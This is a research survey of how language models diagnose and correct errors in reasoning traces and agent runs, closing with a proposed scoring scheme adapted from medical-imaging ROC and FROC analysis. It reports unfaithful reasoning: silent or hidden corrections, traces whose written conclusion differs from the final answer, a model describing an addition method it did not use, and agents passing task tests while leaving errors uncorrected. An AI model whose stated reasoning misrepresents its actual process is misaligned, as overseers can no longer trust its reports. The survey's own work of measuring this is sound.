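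Being told the exact location of the error made almost no difference for most models. PaLM 2 benefited when Tyen and colleagues gave it the location, but they also removed the faulty step from the trace. Here the faulty action had already taken effect, and the agent had to work out how to undo it. Twelve of the 57 errors with a demonstrated fix went uncorrected by every model, with or without a repair plan.

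Some agents admitted the error but did not fix it. On the phone tasks with a demonstrated fix, gpt-oss-20b told the user about the error in 61% of its runs with a repair plan and corrected none. However, the plan had described the error, so the model may have been repeating the prompt rather than making its own diagnosis. Most agents were also continuing from another model's history.

The gap between diagnosis and repair is probably wider for agents than for reasoning traces. A model that writes "a quarter of 180 is 45" has already done most of the repair, but an agent that writes "I enabled roaming on the wrong line" still has to find the right tool, get the user's consent where the rules require it and make the change. A demonstrated fix shows that the error was correctable, but it doesn't show that the agent had the information to find the correction.

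### What a repair implies about the diagnosis

A successful repair is some evidence that the diagnosis was right, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often wrong diagnoses also lead to success. Suppose that half of a model's diagnoses are right and that a right one makes success two to four times as likely, the advantage that Samanta and colleagues found for restarts from a clean prefix. Then 20% to 33% of the successful repairs would follow a wrong diagnosis, and a reader who took every success as proof of a right one would be misled in those cases. The model may also have given no diagnosis. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), two large models reached the right answer in 70% to 77% of trials but explicitly rejected the error in at most 17%.

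Success on the whole task is even weaker evidence. In the part of SecondChance that covers everyday apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place. Some of these runs left a duplicate payment uncorrected.

A failed repair does not show that the diagnosis was wrong. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested how well five models without extended reasoning revised their answers to materials science questions. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the main failure was repeating the same answer in 56.1% of cases, giving a different wrong answer in 28.1%, and identifying the wrong problem in only 9.8%.

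When a model changes a right answer to a wrong one, it is safer to infer that its diagnosis was wrong. In the same benchmark, revision spoiled 342 right answers and corrected 233 wrong ones, and for 69.6% of the spoiled answers, the main cause was criticism of correct work. The diagnosis may still have been right if the first answer rested on a faulty step and the model made a new mistake while correcting that step.

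## Corrections without a diagnosis, and diagnoses that do no work

An accurate diagnosis may play no part in the revision that follows it. Models often return to the right value without writing a diagnosis, so something else must be able to produce the revision. More direct evidence comes from experiments that change a statement in the trace and check whether the answer changes too.

### Silent corrections

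In case (e) of the pen problem, the model writes 135 without comment although the line above still has 40 defective pens. Yee, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, ran an early experiment on this behaviour. They collected correct solutions to school word problems by GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, changed a number in each, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. They checked that the number was essential, so a right final answer meant the model had recovered from the error. Three annotators then sorted the recoveries by hand.

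The annotators called a recovery faithful if the text showed how the model got back to the right value, whether by commenting on the error, redoing the calculation, or stating the right value straight after the wrong one. They called it unfaithful if the right value appeared later with no visible source, or after incoherent text. "Faithful" is therefore broader than "announced", since it includes a model that recalculates 45 without comment and one that reaches the right answer by explicitly rounding, as in case (c). "Visible" and "hidden" would be clearer names for the two kinds of recovery.

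In one experiment, the researchers made the wrong number either 1 or 101 too high. The table gives the results for ASDiv, one of their four sets of problems, as shares of all continuations:

| Model | Visible recoveries, small → large error | Hidden recoveries, small → large error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.9% → 86.0% | 28.5% → 11.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.1% → 1.5% | 61.2% → 84.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.6% → 21.6% | 48.5% → 69.7% |

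All three models recovered more often from the large error, but only GPT-4 usually showed the recovery in its text. Random typing errors earlier in the solution had a similar effect. With ten characters replaced, Claude 3 Opus recovered in at least 98% of cases on every set, up from 62–70%, and almost all of these recoveries were hidden. In GPT-4, the same noise raised visible recoveries by 13 to 17 points. Prompting Claude to carefully notice and fix mistakes raised its visible recoveries from 2–4% to 12–17%, so the prompt's wording partly determines whether a correction is visible.

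The position of the error also mattered, although the researchers tested this only on GPT-4. On SVAMP, another of the four sets, visible recoveries fell from 67.6% when the model had miscopied a number to 13.6% when a wrong result already appeared twice, while hidden recoveries rose from 30.2% to 40.9%. Both fell on the harder GSM8K problems.

Yee and colleagues conclude that separate mechanisms produce the recoveries a model comments on and the ones it doesn't. But a single process could also explain the GPT-4 results on error size. If the model comments only when the evidence of an error is strong, it would comment on a larger share of its recoveries when the errors are larger. Claude's results could come from the same process in a model that seldom comments. Under either explanation, the text was a poor guide to how often these models recovered.

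Those three models were not reasoning models. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve open reasoning models on 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code and law. Each model's trace started with a flawed argument for a wrong answer, written by OpenAI's o3, and the model continued from there. Then o3 recorded which answer the reasoning, the explanation and the final answer each supported. If the position changed along the way, the text had to attribute the change to a specific premise or step, so a bare "wait, that's wrong" would not be enough.

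By their measure, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful, but that figure includes more than silent corrections. An output also fails if the explanation contradicts the reasoning, or if the flawed argument changes neither the model's conclusion nor its answer. Taken literally, that last condition fails even an output in which the model identifies the flaw, rejects the argument and returns to its original answer. Still, the most common failure was an unexplained change of position after the flawed argument. In the gpt-oss models and Magistral-Small, the change often came at the start of the model's own reasoning. In the Qwen and DeepSeek-R1 families, it more often came between the reasoning and the explanation or final answer.

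Only 24.2% of the code outputs and 28.1% of the mathematics outputs were faithful, compared with 70.2% in law. Han and colleagues suggest that in mathematics and code a model has to correct an error before it can finish, so it has more occasions to do so silently. A legal argument can often reach a defensible conclusion in another way.

Reinforcement learning seems to make outputs less faithful. When the developers added it after fine-tuning, the share of faithful outputs fell from 60.1% to 46.3% in MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% in Olmo-3-7B. This is probably because the usual rewards, like the one used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, do not depend on how a model gets back to the right answer.

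### Bypassing an error

A right value after a wrong one may not be a correction at all, because the model may never have used the wrong value. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* separates three outcomes after a researcher alters a step. In a bypass, the model carries on with the correct reasoning as if the altered step were not there. In a self-correction, the text explicitly recognises the inconsistency. In error propagation, the model follows the altered step to a wrong answer. Gemma-2-9B gave these results on school word problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and a collection of hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard):

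| Benchmark | Bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The division between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. A language model assigned the labels, and when the researchers tried four versions of its instructions, the share of continuations without error propagation that it labelled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators, who agreed closely with each other, judged many of the supposed self-corrections to be bypasses. The overall self-correction rate of 27% is therefore probably too high.

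The rate of error propagation did not depend on the instructions, but it rose steeply with problem difficulty. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of continuations on GSM8K and in 64.5% on a set of long arithmetic expressions. On easy problems, the model can evidently reach the answer without the written step. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the only reasoning model in the study, propagated far fewer errors than the other two models (16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard).

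If someone changes 45 to 40 in the pen problem and the model continues with 180 − 45 = 135, we can't tell from the text whether it detected that 40 was wrong or just worked out a quarter of 180 again.

A language model can even change its answer without writing any working. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its internal state through the same layers many times before it answers. After each of 30 passes, they read off which option was leading on a four-choice question. In 32% of cases, one option led for at least three passes before another overtook it and stayed ahead. On a question about what starfish are, for example, the lead went from "fish" to "echinoderm". The new answer was right in 52% of these reversals. Huginn-0125 is one small model with an unusual design, so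 the result doesn't show that ordinary reasoning models revise this way while they write.

### Right answers after wrong traces

Some reasoning models leave an error in the trace and correct it only in the final answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) began the traces of four open models with an arithmetic error written by GPT-5, then compared each trace's conclusion with the model's final answer.

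In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest at $2 each. The error inserted into the trace was 3 + 4 = 6, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B carried it through to a result of $20. Its final answer used 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18, without mentioning the trace.

On GSM8K problems with such slips, the three DeepSeek-R1 distillations reached a right answer after a wrong trace in 55% to 78% of cases and corrected the error within the trace in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B made more of its corrections in the trace, with 42.7% on GSM8K and 81.9% on the harder MATH-500 problems.

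The models may have solved the problem from scratch, without using the trace. To test this, Phan and colleagues hid the question when the model wrote its final answer. The 32B model still recovered in 66.8% of cases, compared with 74.0% when it had the question. The model could not have gone back to the hidden question, but the trace in their example repeats the quantities needed, so it could have redone the calculation from those.

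The same problem also produced an announcement that had no visible effect. After the researchers added the word "Wait" to the trace, the model correctly wrote that something didn't seem right and said it would double-check. It then used 6 eggs again and confirmed $20. Its final answer was $18, but the correction came in later text that did not refer to the announcement or the recheck.

Recoveries of this kind were rare when nobody had inserted an error. On ordinary GSM8K problems, a right answer followed a wrong trace in at most 1.9% of attempts. This is partly because few traces were wrong, but even of the wrong traces, only about 5% to 11% led to a right answer. A model that can add 3 and 4 will easily correct an error inserted into that sum, whereas the errors it makes by itself are more often ones it would make again.

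### What the internal states reveal

A model's own errors can still leave signs in its internal states. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for these signs with a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations as input. They trained it on 100 mathematics problems to predict whether a trace would end in a wrong answer. Its score, AUROC, is the chance that it rates a random wrong trace as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

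For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe scored 0.95. The model's stated confidence was much less informative, with an AUROC of 0.67. It averaged 4.55 out of 5 for wrong traces and 4.87 for right ones. For the four other models that Yuan and colleagues tested on new problems, the probe scored between 0.72 and 0.85.

Part of the signal they describe as awareness of error may instead reflect the difficulty of the problem. In one comparison, a probe scored 0.79 from the first step of the trace alone and 0.80 from the whole trace. Many of the mistakes had presumably not happened by the first step, so the model could not yet have registered them.

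A better test compares right and wrong traces for the same problem. The wrong traces had clearly higher error scores in three of the four standard models, but in Qwen2.5-14B the averages were close, at 0.50 and 0.45. The scores did not differ significantly in the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, although only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces. For that model, the probe may therefore detect hard problems rather than errors.

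The claim that the error can't be seen in the text is also too strong. The comparison used a classifier based on word frequencies, which scored 0.59 on the first step. Such a classifier can't check a calculation, so a careful reader might still notice a mistake that it missed. The probe predicts only whether the final answer will be wrong, not which step is wrong, so it isn't evidence that the model has correctly diagnosed the error without reporting it.

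Yuan and colleagues then tried to improve the answers with the signal in four ways:

- **Steering.** They subtracted the direction associated with errors from the activations as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most 3 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 4 in Qwen2.5-7B, and a strong dose cost the smaller model 6.
- **Selection.** They generated 12 attempts per problem and kept the one with the lowest error score. The smaller model reached 62%, compared with 75% for a majority vote among the attempts.
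- **Revision.** They asked the models to try again. Retrying every answer lowered accuracy by 3 points, and retrying only the answers known to be wrong raised it by 1.
- **Patching.** They replaced activations in a failing run with activations from a successful one. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of the two reduced it to zero.

They conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, meaning that it can be used to detect errors but not to correct them. The patching test is weak support for this because the patch destroyed the model's output, which shows that the method was too crude and leaves open what a gentler one would do. A gentler version in the same test subtracted the error direction and raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47%. But the percentages suggest that the test had about 15 problems, so the gain may be only two more correct answers.

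This conclusion seems to conflict with the work on recovery from inserted errors. Phan and colleagues computed a "critique vector" by subtracting the average activations in ordinary correct runs from those in runs that recovered from an inserted error. Adding the vector to Qwen3-4B's activations raised its accuracy on GSM8K problems with inserted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Adding it also helped models find errors in ProcessBench solutions, by about 5 points. It made Qwen3-4B slightly more likely to reject sound solutions, so some of that gain may come from a greater tendency to flag errors.

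The probe's direction separates traces that end wrong from traces that end right, but moving a model away from it doesn't give the model a method for solving the problem. The critique vector, by contrast, comes from runs in which the model recovered from easily fixed mistakes. Its benefits on ordinary problems were small and uneven. On MATH-500, R1-14B's score rose from 94.2% to 95.6%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 93.0% to 92.8%. So the studies nearly agree about natural errors, and the large effect is specific to inserted ones.

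Researchers cannot always control whether a model bypasses an error, even one they inserted. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports that adding a single probe direction never changed whether Gemma-2-9B bypassed an altered step. Adding eight directions together stopped the error from propagating in 14 of 57 cases.

### Measuring whether a step affects the answer

A model's correct self-check can fail to influence its answer, as in Zhao and colleagues' example of a model that ignored one. Their True-Thinking Score (TTS) measures how much each step influences the answer. They stop the model right after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability it assigns to the answer it gives after its full trace. They repeat this with the numbers in the step slightly changed, with the numbers in the earlier steps changed, and with both changed.

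Let p(c, x) be that probability, where c is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if they are changed, and x is 1 or 0 for the step itself in the same way. Then

necessity = p(1, 1) − p(1, 0)

sufficiency = p(0, 1) − p(0, 0)

TTS = ½ × (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Necessity measures how much the answer depends on the step when the earlier steps are sound. Sufficiency measures how well the step can lead the model to its usual answer when the earlier steps are damaged.

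Suppose the correct trace of the pen problem contains a self-check stating that a quarter of 180 is 45. These invented probabilities show how the score would treat a model that uses the check and a model that does not:

| | p(1, 1) | p(1, 0) | p(0, 1) | p(0, 0) | TTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses the check | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.20 | ½ × (0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26 |
| Model ignores the check | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.20 | ½ × (0 + 0) = 0 |

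Testing only whether the check is necessary barely distinguishes the two models, because the intact trace already contains 45. The difference appears when the earlier steps are damaged and only the check has the right number.

Because the score uses absolute values, a step counts as influential whether it moves the model towards its usual answer or away from it. A false diagnosis that misleads the model can therefore score as high as a true one that helps.

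In the 2026 version of their study, Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most were calculations, but some were self-checks. When the researchers changed the numbers in one of Nemotron3-Nano's self-checks so that the algebra was plainly false, the model's confidence in its answer changed by less than a billionth of a percentage point.

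The score does pick out steps that matter. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring ones. In cases where a model had ignored a correct self-check and answered wrongly, shifting the activations on the words of the check produced the right answer up to about 51% of the time. The check therefore often contained enough information to correct the answer.

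The score can miss the effect of an error announcement because it records the answer immediately after the step, before the model can write anything more. A sentence like "Wait, step 2 is wrong" contains no corrected value, so any effect it has will come from making the model recalculate in the lines that follow, which the test cuts off. A low score for such a sentence therefore doesn't show that it had no effect. The score is a better measure of a diagnosis that includes the correction, such as "a quarter of 180 is 45, not 40".

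### Inserted corrections

A test can avoid the blind spot by letting the model continue after a changed or inserted statement. Kou and colleagues did this with the word "Wait," but their result was inconclusive. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted whole statements into traces for multiple-choice questions. Some statements moved every option to a different letter, and others changed the content of one option.

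Each false statement came in two forms. One read like ordinary reasoning, with a line about checking the options again followed by an incorrect list of them. The other read like a backtrack and began "Wait, a reliable external correction has just come in." The researchers inserted the statements near the beginning, middle or end of the trace and had six open reasoning models continue from there.

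A continuation passed if the model's conclusion matched how it had responded to the false statement. A model that explicitly rejected the statement had to keep its original answer, and a model that went along with it had to change its answer accordingly. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, average pass rates ranged from 45.5% to 58.1%.

Backtracks usually had a more consistent effect than ordinary steps. When the statement moved the options to new letters, QwQ-32B passed in 68.8% of cases with a backtrack and 40.4% with an ordinary step. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a backtrack prompts the model to re-evaluate, while an ordinary step is easier to overlook. But unlike "wait, I made a mistake", their backtrack also appeals to a reliable outside source, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. It also altered the answer options rather than a calculation, so it doesn't test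 a diagnosis of a faulty step.

Explicit rejections matched the conclusion more often than silent acceptance did, but not always. In one trace, QwQ-32B had been heading for option C on a question about median income worldwide. After a "correction" to the options was inserted, it rejected the insertion, objecting that the user had already provided the options, but then chose B. The model was unsure from the start, so perhaps any added sentence could have changed its guess. Inserting a neutral sentence of the same length would help to test this.

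The researchers also ended some traces with an unsupported statement that a wrong option was the final answer. On GPQA Diamond, QwQ-32B gave that option as its answer in only 17.3% of cases. Not following an unsupported conclusion is sensible, but the result means that the last line of a trace may not determine the answer. The egg problem is another example, since the trace concluded $20 but the model answered $18.

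### A description of the wrong procedure

A model can also describe a procedure that it did not use. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that they had traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out that the last digit had to be 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

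The model's answer was right, and the method it described was valid, but it had used a different one. It had probably learned the description from text in which people explain addition, and learned to add separately. If it had made a mistake and written "I forgot to carry the 1", the diagnosis might have referred to a step that its method didn't include.

In this example, the model explained a short sum after doing it. In a reasoning trace, a model may write out the carried digits and use them in later lines, so a reader could check whether one is missing. But when a model produces 180 / 4 = 40 in a single line, its explanation of the slip may be no better than its explanation of 36 + 59.

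### Unnatural traces and redundant steps

Almost all of these experiments use altered traces, and a model may treat a planted error differently from its own. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* concedes that no model would spontaneously write some of its inserted lines, such as a flat assertion that a wrong option is clearly right. The DeepSeek-R1 distillations recovered from most of the slips inserted in GSM8K traces but from only about a tenth of the wrong traces they had produced themselves. Yee and colleagues found calculation errors of the kind they had planted in only seven of the 74 wrong solutions they checked that GPT-4 had written without interference.

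Rates of silent correction in altered traces are therefore poor estimates of the rates in ordinary use. Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable. If an altered step spoils far more answers on hard problems than on easy ones, its strangeness alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Some real situations also resemble the experiments, as when a software tool returns a wrong number and the model has to continue from it.

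Another objection is that a step can be redundant without being insincere. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model calculates the side of an octagon as 10√2 − 10, or about 4.142 inches. It then writes "Wait", recalculates with more decimal places and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of the recheck scored below 0.005, but the recheck was correct and could have mattered if the first calculation had been wrong.

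The sufficiency term should distinguish a redundant check from an ignored one, but it works only if damage to the earlier steps makes the answer less likely. If a model can solve the problem from the question alone, all four probabilities stay near 1 and every step scores close to 0. The 94.5% bypass rate on GSM8K suggests this happens often on easy problems. Many MATH problems are probably easy for a model like Kimi-K2.6, so some of its 35% may reflect easy problems rather than empty reasoning.

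The same ambiguity affects a diagnosis such as "step 2 should be 45". The sentence may only record a correction that the model's internal state already made likely. Replacing it with a different diagnosis would help to show whether this is the case.

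## How to score a stated diagnosis

The final answer doesn't show whether a model found its mistake, so a score also has to record what the model wrote about it. Published tests already do part of this. *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gave models 2,999 solutions to school word problems and separately scored whether they could tell if a solution was sound, identify the first wrong step, and explain why it was wrong. A reason earned credit only if the step was right too. GPT-4-Turbo named the right step in 48.8% of the flawed solutions and also gave the right reason in 46.3%, so it correctly explained nearly every error it located. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 30.6% and 20.3%, so about a third of its correct locations came with a wrong reason.

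*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer about a fault in a cloud computing system only if it gives both the right type of fault and the right faulty component.

Both tests prompt the model for a verdict. No published score seems to follow an unprompted diagnosis from announcement to repair, so the scheme below is a proposal. It takes the separate scores for the error's presence, place and reason from Zeng and colleagues, and the joint rule from Salimi and colleagues. Combining these with the repair and the final answer is new, and the numbers in the worked example are invented.

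### Six entries for each trace

A labeller fills in six entries for each trace. The right-hand column shows them for case (b) of the pen problem, where the model names the subtraction as the error, writes 135 and gets 60.

| Entry | Possible values | Case (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Error present | No, or yes with its origin | Yes, step 2 |
| Error announced | Yes or no | Yes |
| Step named | A step, or none | Step 3 |
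| Fault described | Right, wrong or missing | Wrong |
| Step changed | A step, or none | Step 3 |
| Answer right | Yes or no | Yes |

The origin of an error is the first wrong step, even if the model later corrects it. The labeller should mark the origin on a copy of the trace without the announcement, because a confident "step 3 is wrong" could influence their judgment. The labeller should also record the step the model names and the step it changes separately, because they can differ.

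A trace may contain several announcements. Chen and colleagues' trace-reading tool links each expression of doubt to the step it concerns. In one 97-step trace, these links showed that the model returned to a faulty step more than once. Researchers can fill in a row for each announcement or use only the first, as in the example below, but they should choose in advance.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has 100 traces with one error each and 100 clean traces. The model announces an error in 70 of the faulty traces and 25 of the clean ones. The faulty traces turn out like this:

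| What the model does | Traces | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Names the origin | 42 | 34 |
| Names another step | 20 | 9 |
| Announces an error but names no step | 8 | 3 |
| Announces nothing | 30 | 0 |

The model succeeds in 46% of the faulty traces if only the final answer counts, and in 34% if it must also identify the right step. In 12% of the traces, about a quarter of those with a right answer, the model reaches that answer after a wrong or vague diagnosis. The 34% could fall further if the model must also describe the fault correctly and change the step it named.

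The model names the right step in 60% of its 70 announcements in faulty traces. But a reader doesn't know whether a trace contains an error, so the 25 false alarms matter too. The model is right about both the presence and location of an error in only 44% of all 95 announcements. If only one trace in ten were faulty and the model otherwise behaved the same, that figure would fall to 14%.

The answer was right after 81% of the correct diagnoses (34 of 42) and 43% of the others (12 of 28). Easier errors could explain part of this gap, as with restarts from a clean prefix.

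Counting the eight vague diagnoses as failures gives the 60% above, while leaving them out gives 42 of 62, or 68%. Both figures are worth reporting. Some vague statements identify a step indirectly. "The number of good pens is off" can only refer to step 3, so a labeller can assign it there, but "I made a mistake somewhere" has to stay in its own category.

A researcher could also ask the model which step it meant. Samanta and colleagues used a prompt that requires exactly one step number and forbids solving the problem again. This guarantees an answer, but it should be recorded separately from any diagnosis the model gives unprompted.

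A single summary score does not show these differences. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) describes the ProcessBench score as the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty traces and accuracy on clean ones. Here those accuracies are 42% and 75%, so the score is about 54%. A model with 54% on both would get the same score, but it would find more errors and raise many more false alarms.

The clean traces are essential. Without them, Llama3-8B would have looked better at detecting errors than GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger model, in Zeng and colleagues' test. Llama3-8B rejected 98.3% of the flawed solutions, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4-Turbo, but it accepted only 3.2% of the sound ones, compared with 69.5% for GPT-4-Turbo.

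### Comparing the location with a guess

If each trace in the example has eight candidate steps, a random guess names the right one 12.5% of the time. A standard correction sets chance to 0 and perfect accuracy to 1:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

For the 70 announcements this gives (0.60 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.54.

If the traces differ in length, the researcher has to calculate the chance that a random guess is right for each trace and average those chances, not divide 1 by the average length. With half the traces at 4 steps and half at 12, dividing 1 by the average length of 8 gives 12.5%, but a random guess is right 16.7% of the time.

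Random guessing is also too weak a baseline. If a model notices a mistake soon after making it, the origin will usually be in the last line or two, so a rule that always picks the line just above the announcement would often be right without using the content of any line. If this rule is right in 45% of the 70 cases, using 0.45 as the baseline reduces the corrected score from 0.54 to 0.27, which is a better estimate of what the model's diagnosis adds to the position of the announcement.

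Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always named the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests on failed agent runs. They recommend scoring three rules that use only position, which always name the first, middle or last step. The researcher picks the best rule on a random half of the runs, scores it on the other half, and repeats this over many splits. The method under test gets credit only for accuracy beyond that of the chosen rule. For announcements in a trace, the rules should count back from the point where the model stops to announce an error, because the error it names must be in text it has already written.

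A high baseline can also come from the labels. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. For the rest, the label defaulted to the point where the agent gave up, usually near the end. On the confirmed cases, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

### How medical imaging scores location

Researchers who study how radiologists read images have long had the same problem. Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which, like d′, comes from signal detection theory, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the reader's threshold changes. The reader gives each image one rating for how likely it is to show disease. Because the rating doesn't record where the reader saw disease, a reader who mistakes healthy tissue for a tumour and misses the real one still gets credit for calling the image abnormal. *The FROC paradigm and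 visual search*, a textbook chapter, points out that this makes it harder to tell experts from novices.

In localisation ROC (LROC), the reader also marks the most suspicious place, and a hit counts only if the mark is close enough to a real lesion. *Visual detection and localization of radiographic images*, an early Johns Hopkins study, presented and experimentally confirmed a model that predicts performance on this joint task from the ordinary ROC curve. *Estimation receiver operating characteristic curve and ideal observers for combined detection/estimation tasks* (Clarkson, 2007) extended LROC to any task in which the observer detects something and also estimates one of its properties. For traces, that property could be the type of fault.

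LROC requires exactly one mark on every image, even a healthy one. That works when the prompt requires a step number, but without such a prompt a model may name no step or several. Free-response ROC (FROC) allows any number of marks. Its name comes from a 1961 experiment in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a faint tone in noise, without knowing how many tones there would be. A reasoning model's task is similar, since it can interrupt its reasoning at any point to report an error and the number of errors isn't given in advance.

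FROC divides the number of correctly marked lesions by the number of all lesions, and the number of wrong marks by the number of all images. In the example, suppose that 15 of the 25 false alarms on clean traces name a step. Adding the 20 wrongly named steps in faulty traces gives 35 wrong marks.

| Method | Credit on faulty traces | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ROC | 70 of 100 traces | 25 of 100 clean traces |
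| LROC | 42 of 100 traces | 25 of 100 clean traces |
| FROC | 42 of 100 errors | 35 wrong marks in 200 traces, or 0.175 per trace |

The FROC row leaves out the 18 announcements that name no step, so a study would have to report them separately. The LROC row also departs from the strict method because it allows traces without a mark.

If wrong marks count against a model, it can't score well by blaming everything. The chapter on FROC gives the example of an observer looking for the sun behind thick cloud. If the observer earns a dollar for every correct mark and pays nothing for wrong ones, the best strategy is to mark the whole sky.

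Three details need care when the method moves from images to traces.

If every error has equal weight, a long trace with seven independent errors counts seven times as much as a trace with one. *Lung nodule detection in chest X-rays using synthetic ground-truth data* describes a scoring variant that avoids this problem for lesions. The weights of each patient's lesions add up to 1, so every patient counts equally. The errors in a trace could be weighted the same way.

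**Near misses.** For a round lesion 10 mm wide, the chapter suggests accepting any mark within 10 mm of its centre. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which study failed agents, both report a similar score that accepts a named step within a fixed distance of the true one. But a neighbouring step in a calculation can be sound, like the subtraction at step 3 of the pen problem. Accepting a miss of one step also raises the success rate of a random guess from 12.5% to 34% when there are eight steps and errors are spread evenly over them. It is more informative to keep the exact score and record separately how often the model named the point where the error became visible.

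A radiologist rates their confidence in each mark, and those ratings produce a curve. Announcements in a trace have no ratings, so they give only a single point. A researcher could get a rough rating for each step by continuing the same trace many times and counting how often the model names that step as the error.

### Moving the error

None of these scores shows whether the diagnosis depends on the error. A model might tend to name subtraction steps and be right whenever the error happens to be in one. To test this, a researcher can plant the same error at different steps and check whether the named step changes too.

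In the pen problem, the planted error could make a result 5 too low at either step 2 or step 3:

| Step | Error at step 2 | Error at step 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Defective pens | 180 / 4 = 40 | 180 / 4 = 45 |
| 3. Pens to sell | 180 − 40 = 140 | 180 − 45 = 130 |
| 4. Sets | 140 / 9 = 15.56 | 130 / 9 = 14.44 |

Both versions reach an impossible number of sets at step 4. The researcher cuts them off there and has the model continue each one many times. The score is the share of continuations that put the error at step 2 when it is at step 2, minus the share that do so when it is at step 3. If these are 55% and 15%, the score is 40 points. A model that always puts the error at step 3 scores 0, although its diagnosis is correct for half of the traces.

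Existing experiments come close to this test, but they fix the error's position relative to where the model takes over. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* alters a step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through a solution, then cuts the text straight after it, so a model that always blamed the line above would be right. Phan and colleagues put their errors at the start of the trace, where always blaming the first line would work just as well. To test whether a model can locate an error, some steps after the error need to carry the wrong number forward.

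### Swapping the diagnosis

A different test checks whether the revision depends on the diagnosis. It starts from a trace in which the model has written, for example, "Step 2 is wrong." The researcher cuts the trace after that sentence and prepares three versions:

- one with the original sentence
- one with "Step 3 is wrong" in its place
- one with a neutral sentence of similar length

The model continues each version many times, and a labeller records which step it changes first. If the model changes step 2 after the original and step 3 after the swap, the diagnosis helps direct the revision. If it corrects step 2 equally often in all three versions, it didn't need the diagnosis. The model has to continue the original version again too, because a fresh continuation can differ from the first by chance.

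The inserted sentence shouldn't contain a corrected value, since the model could copy it. The labeller also shouldn't see which sentence the researcher inserted. Kou and colleagues took this precaution in their test of "Wait," and "Next," by removing the inserted word before a judge read the continuation. The insertion test gives the model room to act on the diagnosis, whereas the True-Thinking Score records the answer immediately after a step.

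A model may also reject the false diagnosis, for example by writing that step 3 is fine. These continuations need their own category, because the false diagnosis affected what the model wrote even though the revision didn't follow it. A high rate of following diagnoses isn't a good result in itself, since a model that follows true diagnoses and rejects false ones is more useful than one that follows both.

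No study seems to have run either test in exactly this form. Xiong and colleagues came close to the second by inserting false corrections, but those corrections did not specify a faulty step.

### Who fills in the entries

Reading thousands of traces takes a long time, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Kou and colleagues found that this can reverse a result. They wanted to know whether OLMo-3 revised its work more often after reinforcement learning. A panel of ten annotators with doctoral-level training labelled 60 sentences without seeing any suggested answers, and two models labelled the same sentences. The table gives the estimated share of sentences that revise something:

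| Labeller | Before reinforcement learning | Late in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Revisions became more common by the panel's count but half as common by Qwen2.5-7B's, because Qwen2.5-7B counted many revisions in the early model's text that the panel did not.

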